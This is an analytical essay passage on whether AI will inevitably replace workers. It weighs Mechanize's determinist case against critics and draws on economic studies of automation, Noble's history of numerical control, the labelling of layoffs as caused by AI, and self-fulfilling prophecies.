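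Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist, and their first evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained it in 2022.

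Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated farming, street grids, money, tax officials and standing armies. They think this suggests that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

The third argument is based on failed attempts to suppress technology. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and gave up within five years. Barnett and colleagues accept that regulation held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, oil and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.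 Barnett and colleagues consider human cloning a real but weak counterexample, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a large advantage.

Finally, Barnett and colleagues argue that machines that replace people should beat machines that assist them. A cleaner with a vacuum or a robotic arm can clean rooms faster but still has to be in every room, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without a cleaner. If a cleaner earns $30 an hour and the best tools cut the work to 20 minutes, each room costs at least $10 in wages, even if the tools are free. A robot that cleans alone has no such minimum cost. By the same reasoning, an AI adviser for claims handlers can never reduce the cost of a claim below the handler's wages for the time they still spend on it. The researchers agree that AI will assist workers for a while, but only because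 it cannot yet do the whole job.

This is a good argument about work where, once the machine is good enough, a person adds nothing the customer would pay for. It is weaker where a person and a machine together produce something better than the machine alone, and the example of a clean room doesn't cover that case.

### Carts, concrete and solar panels

Luke Drago gives the fullest reply in *Technocalvinism*, named after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago also has a commercial interest, as he co-founded Workshop Labs, a company developing AI models that each serve one person.

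Drago starts with the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things that different civilisations developed independently. The peoples of Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but built no carts, although the Maya had paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that wheelbarrows and handcarts need no animals, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Drago also cites Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects premodern cases of this kind, argues that they show more workable paths than people tend to assume, but acknowledges that they may have little bearing on modern economies.

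Some of the counterexamples fit a theory based on cost rather well. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, yet it transformed Europe first. Movable type was more expensive to use in China because printers there needed type for thousands of characters, while European printers needed it for a few dozen letters.

Simultaneous invention is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bell and Gray had both been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted. Inventors who share a goal, a literature and likely customers may arrive at the same device because of what they share, which could include an expectation about the future. Historians also have no record of the useful machines that nobody tried to build. Evidence from the isolated societies is less affected by both problems, but it is mixed.

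Drago's most serious complaint is that no evidence could refute the essay's thesis. If a society has not adopted a useful technology, the determinist can say that it eventually will, or that the technology's advantage was never large. Like the sociologists of expectations, determinists need a measure that is independent of the outcome, in their case of the size of a technology's advantage. Even an accurate prediction about the distant future might be of little use to a 45-year-old claims handler, for whom it matters whether the automatic settler arrives in three years or in twenty.

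Drago cites renewable energy as evidence that people can steer technology. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power while it was still more expensive than fossil fuel. Producers learned by making more of it, and it became competitive. Drago hopes that AI tools for workers can follow the same course. Barnett and colleagues could answer that electricity is an easy case, because a home runs equally well on power from any source. They disagree with Drago mainly about whether a tool for workers could ever be that close a substitute for a machine that works alone. Drago's case relied partly on AI agents being unreliable in 2025, and it has weakened as agents have improved.

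### Inevitability as a recruiting argument

*The future of AI is already written* ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. Drago thinks this contradicts the paper's argument, since nobody needs to recruit for an inevitable outcome, and compares it to Marx writing a pamphlet to start a revolution that he considered certain. The objection doesn't quite succeed, because Barnett and colleagues say that full automation is inevitable but that its timing can change. They want it sooner because they expect it to bring great wealth and longer lives.

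But the claim of inevitability is itself a narrative about AI and work, and it could affect what developers build whether or not it is true. An engineer with doubts about replacing claims handlers might turn down a job at a company that does so. But if somebody else will build the system anyway, turning down the job saves no handler's job and costs the engineer a salary. Drago calls this argument the movement's most effective recruiting tactic, and notes how few people can do advanced AI research. Nobody has measured how many engineers it has persuaded.

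*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines how people argue for this kind of certainty about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It traces the reasoning to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who wrote in 1983 that a technological transformation of humanity was coming and that the technical route to it was unimportant. By 1993 Vinge had added a social cause, arguing that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who predicts AGI must assume that intelligence need not be biological, that long-run history is a guide to the future, and that technical progress will stay exponential. Calling AGI inevitable requires certainty about all three, which knowledge of how today's systems work can't provide.

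They conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. This is an interpretation of published arguments, and they did not test what any company would otherwise have done. It also doesn't show that the competitors are wrong. Companies compete to build AGI because they expect to gain from it, and they may expect that because the technology really is promising.

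### Directed technical change

The economists' version of the view allows technology to develop along different paths. In 1932 the British economist John Hicks suggested that when labour becomes more expensive relative to other inputs, inventors look for ways to use less of it. W.E.G. Salter later objected that a firm wants to cut its total costs, and that a dollar saved on materials is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages. One answer is that the same invention saves more where labour is more expensive. A machine that removes an hour of work from each claim saves $20 where labour costs $20 an hour and $40 where it costs $40. Its inventor can charge more where wages are higher, and so has more reason to develop it for customers there.

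Starting in the late 1990s, Daron Acemoglu developed this idea into the theory of directed technical change, in which inventors work on whatever prices and market size make most profitable. The two can conflict. If claims handlers become scarce, each handler's work is worth more, so a tool that helps one is more valuable, but it also has fewer potential buyers. During the American Civil War, British mills lost much of their American cotton and turned to Indian cotton, which needed different machines. Inventors then took out many more patents on this machinery because the market for it had grown.

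When a machine replaces workers instead of assisting them, the theory gives a simpler answer. In the model that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, set out, a firm automates a task when

*W / A > P*

where *W* is the wage, *A* is how much a worker produces compared with one machine, and *P* is the cost of renting the machine. If a worker earns $60,000 a year and does as much as two machines, the firm automates once a machine costs less than $30,000. A higher wage always makes automation more attractive, both to firms that might buy the machines and to those that might invent them. The rule has no term for what anyone believes AI is for.

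### How far belief could move a $60,000 decision

Suppose an insurer spends $60,000 a year, including benefits and payroll taxes, on one person who records claims and chases missing papers. A system that could do the same work would cost $90,000 to install, or $30,000 a year if the insurer spreads it over three years and ignores interest. The licence would add $12,000 a year, and checking the output and correcting mistakes another $10,000. The total would be $52,000 a year, $8,000 less than the insurer spends now.

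Now suppose managers would give up as much as a tenth of the wage to act on their beliefs about the future. One manager expects all such work to disappear and would pay an extra $6,000 a year to gain experience with automation. Another thinks experienced staff will prove valuable in ways nobody can yet list, and wants to save at least $6,000 before letting anyone go.

| Yearly cost of the system | Manager who values staff | Manager who only compares costs | Manager who expects full automation |
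|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | Automates | Automates | Automates |
| $57,000 | Keeps the worker | Automates | Automates |
| $63,000 | Keeps the worker | Keeps the worker | Automates |
| $75,000 | Keeps the worker | Keeps the worker | Keeps the worker |

A manager's beliefs change the decision only when the system costs between $54,000 and $66,000. If the cost falls by 30% a year, it passes through that range in just under seven months, after which the most and least enthusiastic managers have the same system. If it falls by 5% a year, the difference lasts almost four years. The determinist's claim that choices only delay the outcome is therefore most plausible for technologies that are getting cheaper quickly.

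The band is wider when nobody knows the true cost. Suppose the insurer can't tell whether mistakes will cost $5,000 or $35,000 a year. The total is then between $47,000 and $77,000, and a manager may rely on a general view of AI to choose which estimate to trust. A trial period would narrow the range.

The example also takes the system's price as given. Evidence that buyers respond to prices doesn't show whether a narrative helped set those prices years earlier by influencing which machines developers worked on.

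### Tomatoes, birth rates and patents

When the bracero programme ended, economists could study an unusually abrupt change in the supply of labour. From 1942 to 1964, agreements with Mexico brought seasonal workers, called braceros, to American farms, eventually almost half a million a year. President John F. Kennedy said the programme clearly harmed the wages and employment of American farm workers, and the Johnson administration ended it on the last day of 1964.

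In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) collected state records from government archives and compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none. Their model implied that if farmers could not change their methods, wages would rise by about 12% in a state where braceros had made up 30% of seasonal workers. Instead, wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers than elsewhere, and American workers did not take more of the farm jobs.

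The likely reason is that farmers changed their methods or their crops. Machines that roughly doubled the number of tomatoes a worker could harvest had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought them. After the braceros left, Californian growers adopted them at once, while growers in Ohio, which the change did not affect, made no such shift. No comparable machines existed for crops such as asparagus, strawberries and lettuce, and production of most such crops fell. Clemens and colleagues also examined votes in Congress, which suggest that farmers had not simply stopped defending the programme once they had machines. Support collapsed only among members from states that did not depend on braceros.

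The growers had known about the harvester for years, so a new idea about the future of farming probably doesn't explain their sudden interest. But a narrative did play a part earlier, when a widely repeated account of what braceros did to wages helped change the law. The new law made labour scarce, and growers bought machines. Clemens and colleagues found that Kennedy's claim about braceros and wages rested mainly on a government commission that had gathered anecdotes and ignored the available wage data.

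Acemoglu and Restrepo link the adoption of factory robots to ageing. Younger and middle-aged workers do most of the manual work in factories, and they become scarce as the workforce ages. The researchers compared the growth of robots across countries from 1993 to 2014 with the change in the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. A rise of 10 percentage points in that ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3. Ageing alone explained about 35% of the differences between countries. They estimate that the gap in robot adoption between the United States and Germany would have been half as large if the two had aged alike.

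Ageing could be a result of technology, for instance if factory jobs attract young immigrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also predicted ageing from birth rates in earlier decades, which later enthusiasm for robots cannot have altered, and found much the same pattern. Ageing had no similar effect on computers or hand-operated machine tools. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo did not measure what people in these countries said or believed about robots. Ageing may also lead a country to talk about robots as helpers, and that talk might explain some of the effect.

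Both studies deal mostly with firms adopting machines, but the design claim is about what developers invent. The best evidence on that comes from patents. In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) followed 3,236 firms that held just over half of the world's automation patents in machinery from 1997 to 2011. They identified these patents by finding technical categories in which words like "robot" and "automatic" were common. They then estimated the wages each firm's customers paid, using data from 41 countries and inferring from the firm's earlier patents where it sold its machines. Two German firms could therefore have customers paying different wages if one sold mostly to France and the other to Japan.

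Hémous and colleagues found that when the wages of customers' low-skilled workers rose by 1%, firms applied for 2% to 5% more automation patents two years later. The same firms' other machinery patents did not respond. When Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 made low-skilled labour cheaper, foreign firms that sold more to Germany invented less automation than comparable firms did. This is strong evidence that labour costs influence the direction of invention. It also counts against a strictly fixed path, since a labour reform in one country changed what engineers in others worked on. Inventions also build on earlier ones, and when the researchers simulated a lasting narrowing of the pay gap between high-skilled and low-skilled workers, these spillovers roughly doubled the direct effect on automation's share of machinery patents.

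However, their method cannot show that narratives are unimportant. To isolate the effect of wages, the researchers removed everything that firms in the same country or industry had in common in a given year. If every machine maker in 2005 had come to believe that factories without workers were the future, the comparison would have removed that belief too. A narrative could have raised automation everywhere while wages determined which firms automated more.

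It is also uncertain how well these results carry over to AI. The patents cover machines that mostly replaced manual workers, and higher pay for high-skilled workers reduced automation patents, probably because such workers design, run and maintain the machines. Language models can do some of the work of highly paid people, so higher wages for these people might now lead to more automation patents. The University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, a press release on the study, calls for research on this question.

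### When the tax code changes the price

Employers compare costs after tax, and the United States taxes labour much more heavily than machines. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates the effective tax on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the tax reform of 2017. About half of that fall came from more generous depreciation rules, which let firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

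If taxes take 30% of the $60,000 that the insurer spends on the worker, the worker keeps $42,000. A $50,000 system saves the insurer $10,000, so the insurer buys it. But the country then spends $50,000 on equipment to do work that somebody would have done for $42,000.

In the researchers' model, ideal taxes would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, and adopting them would raise employment by about 4%. If those taxes were politically impossible, the model supports an extra tax of about 10% on automation. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that, so the insurer's system would have to cost less than about $53,900. This tax would reduce output only slightly, because firms that would barely break even on automation gain almost nothing from it. For the same reason, a manager whose beliefs lead them to automate a little too eagerly costs the firm very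 little, so competition will be slow to correct the habit, even though the worker loses a job.

The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that this analysis overlooks what people can do once a machine takes over their task, as when a shop moves its cashiers to other work. How much that matters depends on how quickly displaced workers find equally productive jobs. The employment gains also come from a model, and nobody has observed them after an actual reform.

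The economists' version of this view is compatible with the claim that narratives shape policy, because legislatures set taxes. If warnings about AI persuaded Congress to tax labour less or machines more, they would change which systems employers buy, even if every engineer and manager ignored the warnings.

### Competition as a filter

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, takes a position between Mechanize and its critics. He argues that determinists and their opponents can both be right, because they study different scales. A historian who follows one invention closely sees accidents, quarrels and choices, while someone who compares whole societies over centuries sees convergence, because economic and military competition weeds out societies that forgo powerful technologies.

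Japan illustrates both scales. Its rulers were able to restrict foreign contact for more than two centuries. After American steam warships arrived in 1853, keeping those restrictions became dangerous, and within a few decades Japan had railways, telegraphs and a modern army. Foreign pressure made some kind of industrialisation hard to avoid, but it did not determine who would own the railways or what rights the workers would have.

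In the insurance business, competition would hurt a company that kept paying $60,000 for work that its rivals bought for $30,000. It would not favor a settler over an adviser, or the reverse, if both earned about the same profit, and it would not determine how many claims a person must review. The pressure is also weaker when there is less competition, so an insurer with few rivals can keep its handlers for years, or replace them with a system that saves nothing, and stay in business.

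## The view that narratives serve those who tell them

Writers who hold the third view argue that managers, investors and vendors favour machines that increase their own power or income, and then present those machines as inevitable progress. An insurer's managers, for example, might buy a claims system that saves no money because they want more control over their staff or a better reception from investors. If these writers are right, the replacement narrative is mostly a justification or a sales pitch, and a different narrative would change little while the same people made the decisions.

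Purpose, a creative agency that works on social causes, recently made a version of this argument in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. After more than 50 interviews with experts on technology, labour and narratives, it concluded that the usual stories about AI strengthen technology companies at workers' expense. For example, people who believe AI is too complicated for outsiders will leave its design to the companies that sell it. The evidence is experts' opinions, and an agency that sells communications work has its own reasons to think narratives matter.

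### Two ways to automate a machinist

*Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published 1984) describes how American industry automated machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into parts. By the end of the Second World War, factories had automatic machines for parts they made in huge numbers. But most metalworking was done in small batches, on general-purpose machines that a skilled machinist set up and guided. To automate this work, engineers needed a machine that could make a new part when given a new program, and they found two ways to write the program.

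With record-playback, a machinist read the drawing and made the first part by hand, or guided a stylus over a model of it, while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back made the machine repeat them and produce a copy. Engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated such a system in 1947. It was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, about as good as the copying machines then on sale.

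With numerical control, a programmer in an office described the part's shape mathematically and specified every cut in advance, without anyone making a first part. The programmer, usually with a computer's help, turned this description into coded instructions on tape, which the machine followed. Programming took longer because the programmer had to spell out what a machinist did by sight, sound and feel. Noble compares numerical control to a loom that weaves from punched cards, and record-playback to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance.

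Both methods were meant to reduce the need for skilled labour. GE's engineers promoted record-playback as a way for a few outstanding machinists to make tapes that lower-paid operators could run. In the terms used for AI, it would have augmented some machinists and replaced others. But record-playback left the programming on the shop floor, where a union could bargain over it.

### Why numerical control won, according to Noble

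The United States Air Force paid for most of the early development of numerical control. It funded the inventor John Parsons and then engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who demonstrated a working machine in September 1952. That month *Scientific American* carried long articles on the technology by two of the MIT engineers, William Pease and Gordon Brown, and a full-page advertisement for their company, which offered to build such systems. The publicity did not create a market, and by 1955 no aircraft company would risk its own money on a system. The Air Force then used a programme for modernising machine tools, with about $60 million in its 1956 budget, to create one. Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* puts military spending on development alone at $62 million.

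GE dropped record-playback at about the time it accepted a large order for numerical control equipment. Its engineers remembered several ordinary commercial reasons for the decision. The system was unfinished, it had about 200 electronic tubes, and visitors complained that it copied any error in the model. GE also sold only to machine tool makers, who were reluctant to make their own designs obsolete.

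Noble thinks the main obstacle to record-playback was that managers did not want to depend on machinists. GE's workers won a national strike in early 1946, and disputes over pay and the speed of work continued in Schenectady for years. One GE engineer recalled that record-playback left the machinist in control of the machine, while numerical control put management in control, and asked "why shouldn't we have control over it?"

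The best evidence for this motive comes from Ford. Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor there, spent a few hours teaching two machinists a simple way to program numerically controlled machines, then compared their work on three parts with the programming office's. The machinists' tapes took a quarter of the time and cost a fifth as much. Ford's toolroom in Dearborn used the method for a year and a half. When the union asked in contract talks for its members to keep the programming, Ford refused and ordered Kuhn to stop. Because the machines and the parts were the same, differences in the technology can't explain the decision. However, this account comes from Kuhn himself, who had lost the argument.

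Even if Kuhn was right about the costs, Ford may still have been pursuing profit. If an office program cost $1,000 and a machinist's program $200, Ford paid an extra $800 per part to keep the work away from the union. That would have been profitable if machinists who controlled the programming could have won a large enough pay rise. It is hard to tell whether managers wanted control for its own sake, as in Noble's account, or wanted the rents that Acemoglu and colleagues think firms automate to capture.

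### What machinists did with it

Numerical control did not remove machinists as completely as its promoters hoped. Metal varies, cutting tools wear and programs contain mistakes, so somebody had to watch the machine. Operators could usually override the programmed speed with a dial, which they used to protect tools and parts, and sometimes to set their own pace. At GE's engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers responded to idle machines and scrapped parts in 1968 by trying to give operators more say over the work, an experiment they ended in the mid-1970s. Later machines had their own small computers, so operators could correct programs on the spot.

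B. Kuttner, president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, went further in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, writing that small workshops had embraced numerical control and that he had never seen the change succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. He conceded that aircraft factories separated programming from cutting, but said these factories had under 10% of installed machines. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied that a 1983 survey found 60% of numerically controlled equipment in plants with more than 100 employees. But those plants also had 60% of all machine tools, so by then numerical control was no more concentrated in large plants than machine tools in general.

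Keeping some control of the machines did not protect most machinists' jobs. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* finds that industries more exposed to computerised machine tools between 1970 and 2010 raised their productivity and cut production employment, though union members were shielded from the job losses. This fits Noble's view that a machine's effects depend partly on workers' bargaining power, but the study can't show how record-playback would have affected employment.

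### The shapes no machinist could record

A simpler explanation for the success of numerical control is that it could make parts that record-playback could not. New fighter aircraft needed light structural parts with complicated curves and very small tolerances. Record-playback could reproduce only movements a person could already make, and nobody can steer a cutter accurately along five axes at once, but a programmer can describe such a movement in numbers. The Air Force therefore had a good reason, unrelated to unions, to pay for numerical control. Once it had done so, other industries could buy a well-developed technology.

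Noble answers that machinists could handle more than 90% of metalworking jobs, so the needs of aircraft makers don't explain why everybody else went without record-playback. He also argues that the Air Force could have avoided the problem. It wanted heavily equipped planes with modest engines, so it had to save weight in the frame. The Soviet Union used larger engines and simpler airframes. The engine thrust of its MiG-19 was 0.70 times the plane's weight, compared with 0.38 for the American F-86. The requirement therefore came from a choice about aircraft design, but once the Air Force had made that choice, numerical control was the better tool.

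Record-playback also survived in robots. Joseph Engelberger, whose company made the first industrial robots, considered numerical control in 1959 and found it too expensive. Workers instead taught each robot by guiding its arm through the task, and General Motors bought the first robot in 1961. General Motors had fought its own union over pay in 1946, so a wish for control evidently didn't stop managers from buying record-playback when the alternative was impractical.

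The case shows that engineers had two workable designs in 1947 and that buyers' wishes helped decide which one they developed. It can't establish that record-playback would have been as good after 20 years of similar funding, because it never received that funding. Some of the evidence on motives is also thin, because Noble relied partly on interviews held decades later and the Air Force had destroyed important records before the research began.

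The case counts somewhat against the claim that narratives shape the systems developers build. In November 1946 *Fortune* magazine published "Machines Without Men", an article about factories that would need no workers. It inspired Lowell Holmes, one of the two engineers who built GE's record-playback system. Eric Leaver, who co-wrote the article, built a very similar system in Canada after rejecting numerical control as expensive and complicated. Both engineers took the story seriously, yet they built systems that still needed machinists, and buyers chose numerical control instead. Noble nevertheless attributes some independent influence to ideas, including engineers' enthusiasm for computers and their low opinion of manual skill.

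### Wages as the size of the market

AI companies sell to employers and need to persuade investors that those employers will spend a lot. One way to do this is to measure AI's potential market by the wages workers earn. When Barnett and colleagues launched Mechanize in 2025, they described its potential market as everything workers earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. By comparison, the world spends less than $2 trillion a year on software.

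The same comparison works for a single customer. Suppose an insurer has 20 claims handlers who each cost $60,000 a year. A vendor that sells the claims adviser as ordinary office software, at $100 a month for each handler, earns $24,000 a year. A vendor that sells the automatic settler as a replacement for ten handlers can cite a saving of $600,000 a year. If it charges a third of that, it earns $200,000, more than eight times as much. Investors who value such companies at ten times yearly revenue would value the first contract at $240,000 and the second at $2 million.

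An adviser that doubled the handlers' speed would save the insurer just as much if the insurer then dismissed ten of them. The prices differ because the vendor invites the buyer to compare each product with something different. So a vendor has reason to talk about replacement even when its product mostly assists people. A frightening forecast can serve the vendor as well as a boast, because an investor who hears that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs also learns how large the vendor's sales might be. The incentive also affects what vendors build, since one that expects to set its price by salaries will prefer a product that visibly replaces salaried workers. But competition limits the gain. If several vendors can supply the settler, its price will fall toward the cost of providing it, however high the wages it replaces.

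### Why an employer might blame AI

AI-washing means attributing to AI a decision, such as a layoff, that managers made mainly for other reasons. A company that says it is laying people off because it hired too many or because sales are falling admits a mistake or a weakness. If it cites AI instead, the layoffs look like modern management. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, a newsletter article about management, lists further motives. Executives want to show investors that they are efficient and to frighten the remaining staff into using AI. Technology companies that spend tens of billions on AI have to cut other costs to pay for it. Because they sell AI, they can also use their own smaller workforce to demonstrate it. The article quotes the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong, who thinks it is politically safer for American companies to blame AI than the government's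 tariffs.

In October 2025, Amazon announced about 14,000 office job cuts in a message that stressed how AI was transforming business. Days later, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least for the moment, and attributed them to the company's culture.

### Counting the layoffs attributed to AI

The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed employees find work. It adds up the job cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. Its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists AI as the reason for 54,836 of the cuts announced in 2025, less than 5% of the total. The figure for the first eleven months of 2026 was 142,393, or 21%, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the firm's data.

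Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 5,711 job cuts announced by insurance companies in November 2026, the most in any month on record. Employers attributed 28% of all cuts that month to AI. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, of the firm behind the report, as saying that insurers and makers of consumer goods now cite AI, as well as technology companies.

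These figures show how often employers name AI, which may differ from how often AI is the cause. They also include planned cuts. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The monthly numbers vary widely, with AI-related cuts in November more than 16 times as high as in October.

Total announced cuts fell by 41% while those attributed to AI rose by 160%. Much of the fall came from the end of mass dismissals by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, which accounted for about 315,000 cuts in 2025. But cuts for all other reasons also fell, from roughly 800,000 in the first eleven months of 2025 to 550,000 or fewer a year later. This pattern could mean that employers have begun to say "AI" where they used to say "restructuring", or that AI has started to displace workers while the rest of the economy has improved. We can't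 tell which from the totals alone.

Other evidence suggests that relabelling explains a good part of it. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a study in which more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment, and almost as many saw no effect on productivity. The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs* cites data showing that companies that used AI intensively had increased their workforce by 10%, although growing companies may have more money to spend on AI. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be accelerating, but it found no acceleration. The firm suspected that some companies were presenting ordinary layoffs as good news.

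Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers, in the notices they must file before mass layoffs, whether technology or automation was a cause. For most of the first year, no company said yes, including Amazon. Companies may be more careful on an official form than in a press release, which would support the charge of AI-washing. They may also fear that saying yes would attract politicians' attention, in which case the forms understate AI's role.

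Some of these explanations may still be true. Most of the studies look back over years when AI systems were much weaker, and a company that cuts staff now because it expects better systems next year is not lying about its reason. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast, which is whether a layoff plan names the work that AI changes. For example, outsiders can check an insurer's statement that its system now settles windscreen claims, which they cannot do if the insurer mentions only "AI-driven efficiency".

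### Warnings that cost the speaker something

The sales-pitch explanation works less well for public warnings. A vendor could tell insurers privately how many salaries its product saves, and tell everybody else that AI helps people do their jobs. Dario Amodei instead made the forecast about entry-level jobs in public, and has suggested taxing AI companies to help those who lose out. A person interested only in sales would probably avoid such warnings, because they give legislators a reason to restrict or tax the company and workers a reason to resist its products.

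Sceptics reply that investors' money arrives now and goes to the company whose chief executive made the warning, while any regulation comes later and applies to its competitors too. A large company may even gain from rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. This is possible, but the same reasoning could make almost any statement look like a sales pitch. Vendors' interests also don't all favour the same story. Google sells AI too, but Work Forward describes a paper by two Google economists that disputes that AI caused the fall in young Americans' employment. A better test would be to compare what one company tells investors, customers, legislators and its own staff in the same month, because a story driven by self-interest should change with the audience.

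People who tell a narrative that serves their interests may also believe it. Those who expect AI to replace most workers are more likely to found AI companies, and investors are more likely to fund them. Neither their sincerity nor their financial interest shows whether their forecasts are correct.

A story told for selfish reasons can still do harm. Suppose an insurer lays off 50 claims handlers because it has lost customers, but says that AI has taken over their work. Directors of a rival insurer read this and ask why their own company has not made the same saving. The rival's managers then issue a tender for a system that settles claims automatically, and stop hiring trainees. The first insurer's announcement did not cause its own layoffs, but it changed what the rival bought. Work Forward describes a spiral of this kind, and cites a survey in which most executives had already cut staff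 in anticipation of AI.

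## The view that expectations decide when two outcomes are possible

People who hold the fourth view accept that capability, cost and self-interest usually determine whether firms replace workers. But they think that sometimes, with the same technology, wages and owners, firms could either keep their staff or replace them, and either outcome would last once established. In those cases, people's expectations can determine which one happens. In other cases, a story about replacement changes little, however many people believe it.

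### How a rumour breaks a sound bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) used the title phrase for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example is an imaginary bank in 1932 that is solvent and has plenty of cash, but a rumour spreads that it is failing. Some depositors queue to take their money out, others see the queue and join it, and within two days the bank has failed. The depositors conclude that the rumour was right. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

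Merton also gave a real example, in which white trade unionists regarded Black workers as strikebreakers and so kept them out of their unions. Many Black workers, shut out of most other jobs, took the work that strikers had left. Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions later admitted Black workers, which suggests that exclusion had produced the behaviour that seemed to justify it.

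In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) sets two conditions for calling a belief self-fulfilling. The first is that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If claims software would have been cheaper than human claims handlers whatever anyone believed, a forecast that it would replace them was accurate but not self-fulfilling. Biggs doubts some of Merton's own examples for this reason. Whites who denied Black children good schools may have acted out of hatred and used the belief that the children were less intelligent as an excuse. Managers who want more control over their staff could use forecasts about AI in the same way.

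Biggs's second condition is that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this is why, so Biggs calls it a convention. The bank's depositors don't know they caused the failure.

This kind of mistake is hard to discover afterwards. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* points out that people have no reason to look for an error in a prediction that comes true. An insurer that stops training claims handlers because it expects software to replace them may find in five years that it has too few handlers and must buy the software. The forecast will look sound, and nobody will see how well the handlers it never trained would have done.

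### Shiller on fear and spending

In *Narrative Economics*, the economist Robert Shiller (2017) argued that popular stories help cause booms and recessions. He described a recession as a time when many people have decided to make do with their old furniture or put off hiring. He admitted that no controlled experiment had shown that changes in narratives cause economic fluctuations, and that it is hard to rule out that bad times produce gloomy stories instead.

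Shiller applied the idea to AI in a June 2026 *New York Times* essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune republished as *We have to stop freaking out about A.I* (2026). Shiller thinks AI could lower employment but worries more about people's fear that it will. People who expect to lose their jobs may decide not to buy a bigger house or pay for an expensive school. If millions do so, firms sell less and hire fewer people, and the weak job market seems to confirm the fear. The essay ends by appealing to the leaders of AI companies, arguing that alarming publicity may help them sell their products but that selling anything is harder in a recession.

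The main historical evidence is the Great Depression. Shiller cites the economist Christina Romer, who found that the stock market crash of 1929 could not have caused it directly, since only about 2% of American households owned shares. The main cause was a collapse in consumer spending, which Romer attributed to sudden uncertainty about future incomes. Shiller believes that stories about machines taking jobs made the slump worse, but he does not estimate by how much. He also cites a recent paper on President Franklin Roosevelt's radio address of April 1935. Spending rose significantly in cities where more people were exposed to the broadcast. Words can evidently affect spending, although Roosevelt was describing government programmes as well as reassuring people.

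Some evidence also comes from firms. Flynn and Sastry, economists at Yale and Princeton, used language-processing software to measure the narratives that firms adopt. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The macroeconomics of narratives* (2024), firms expanded after adopting optimistic narratives, even though these narratives did not predict how well the firms would do. Using these measurements in a model of the business cycle, Flynn and Sastry estimated that narratives explained 32% of the fall in output in the early 2000s recession and 18% in the Great Recession. These estimates depend on the model and cover business narratives in general, so they don't show how much fear of AI matters.

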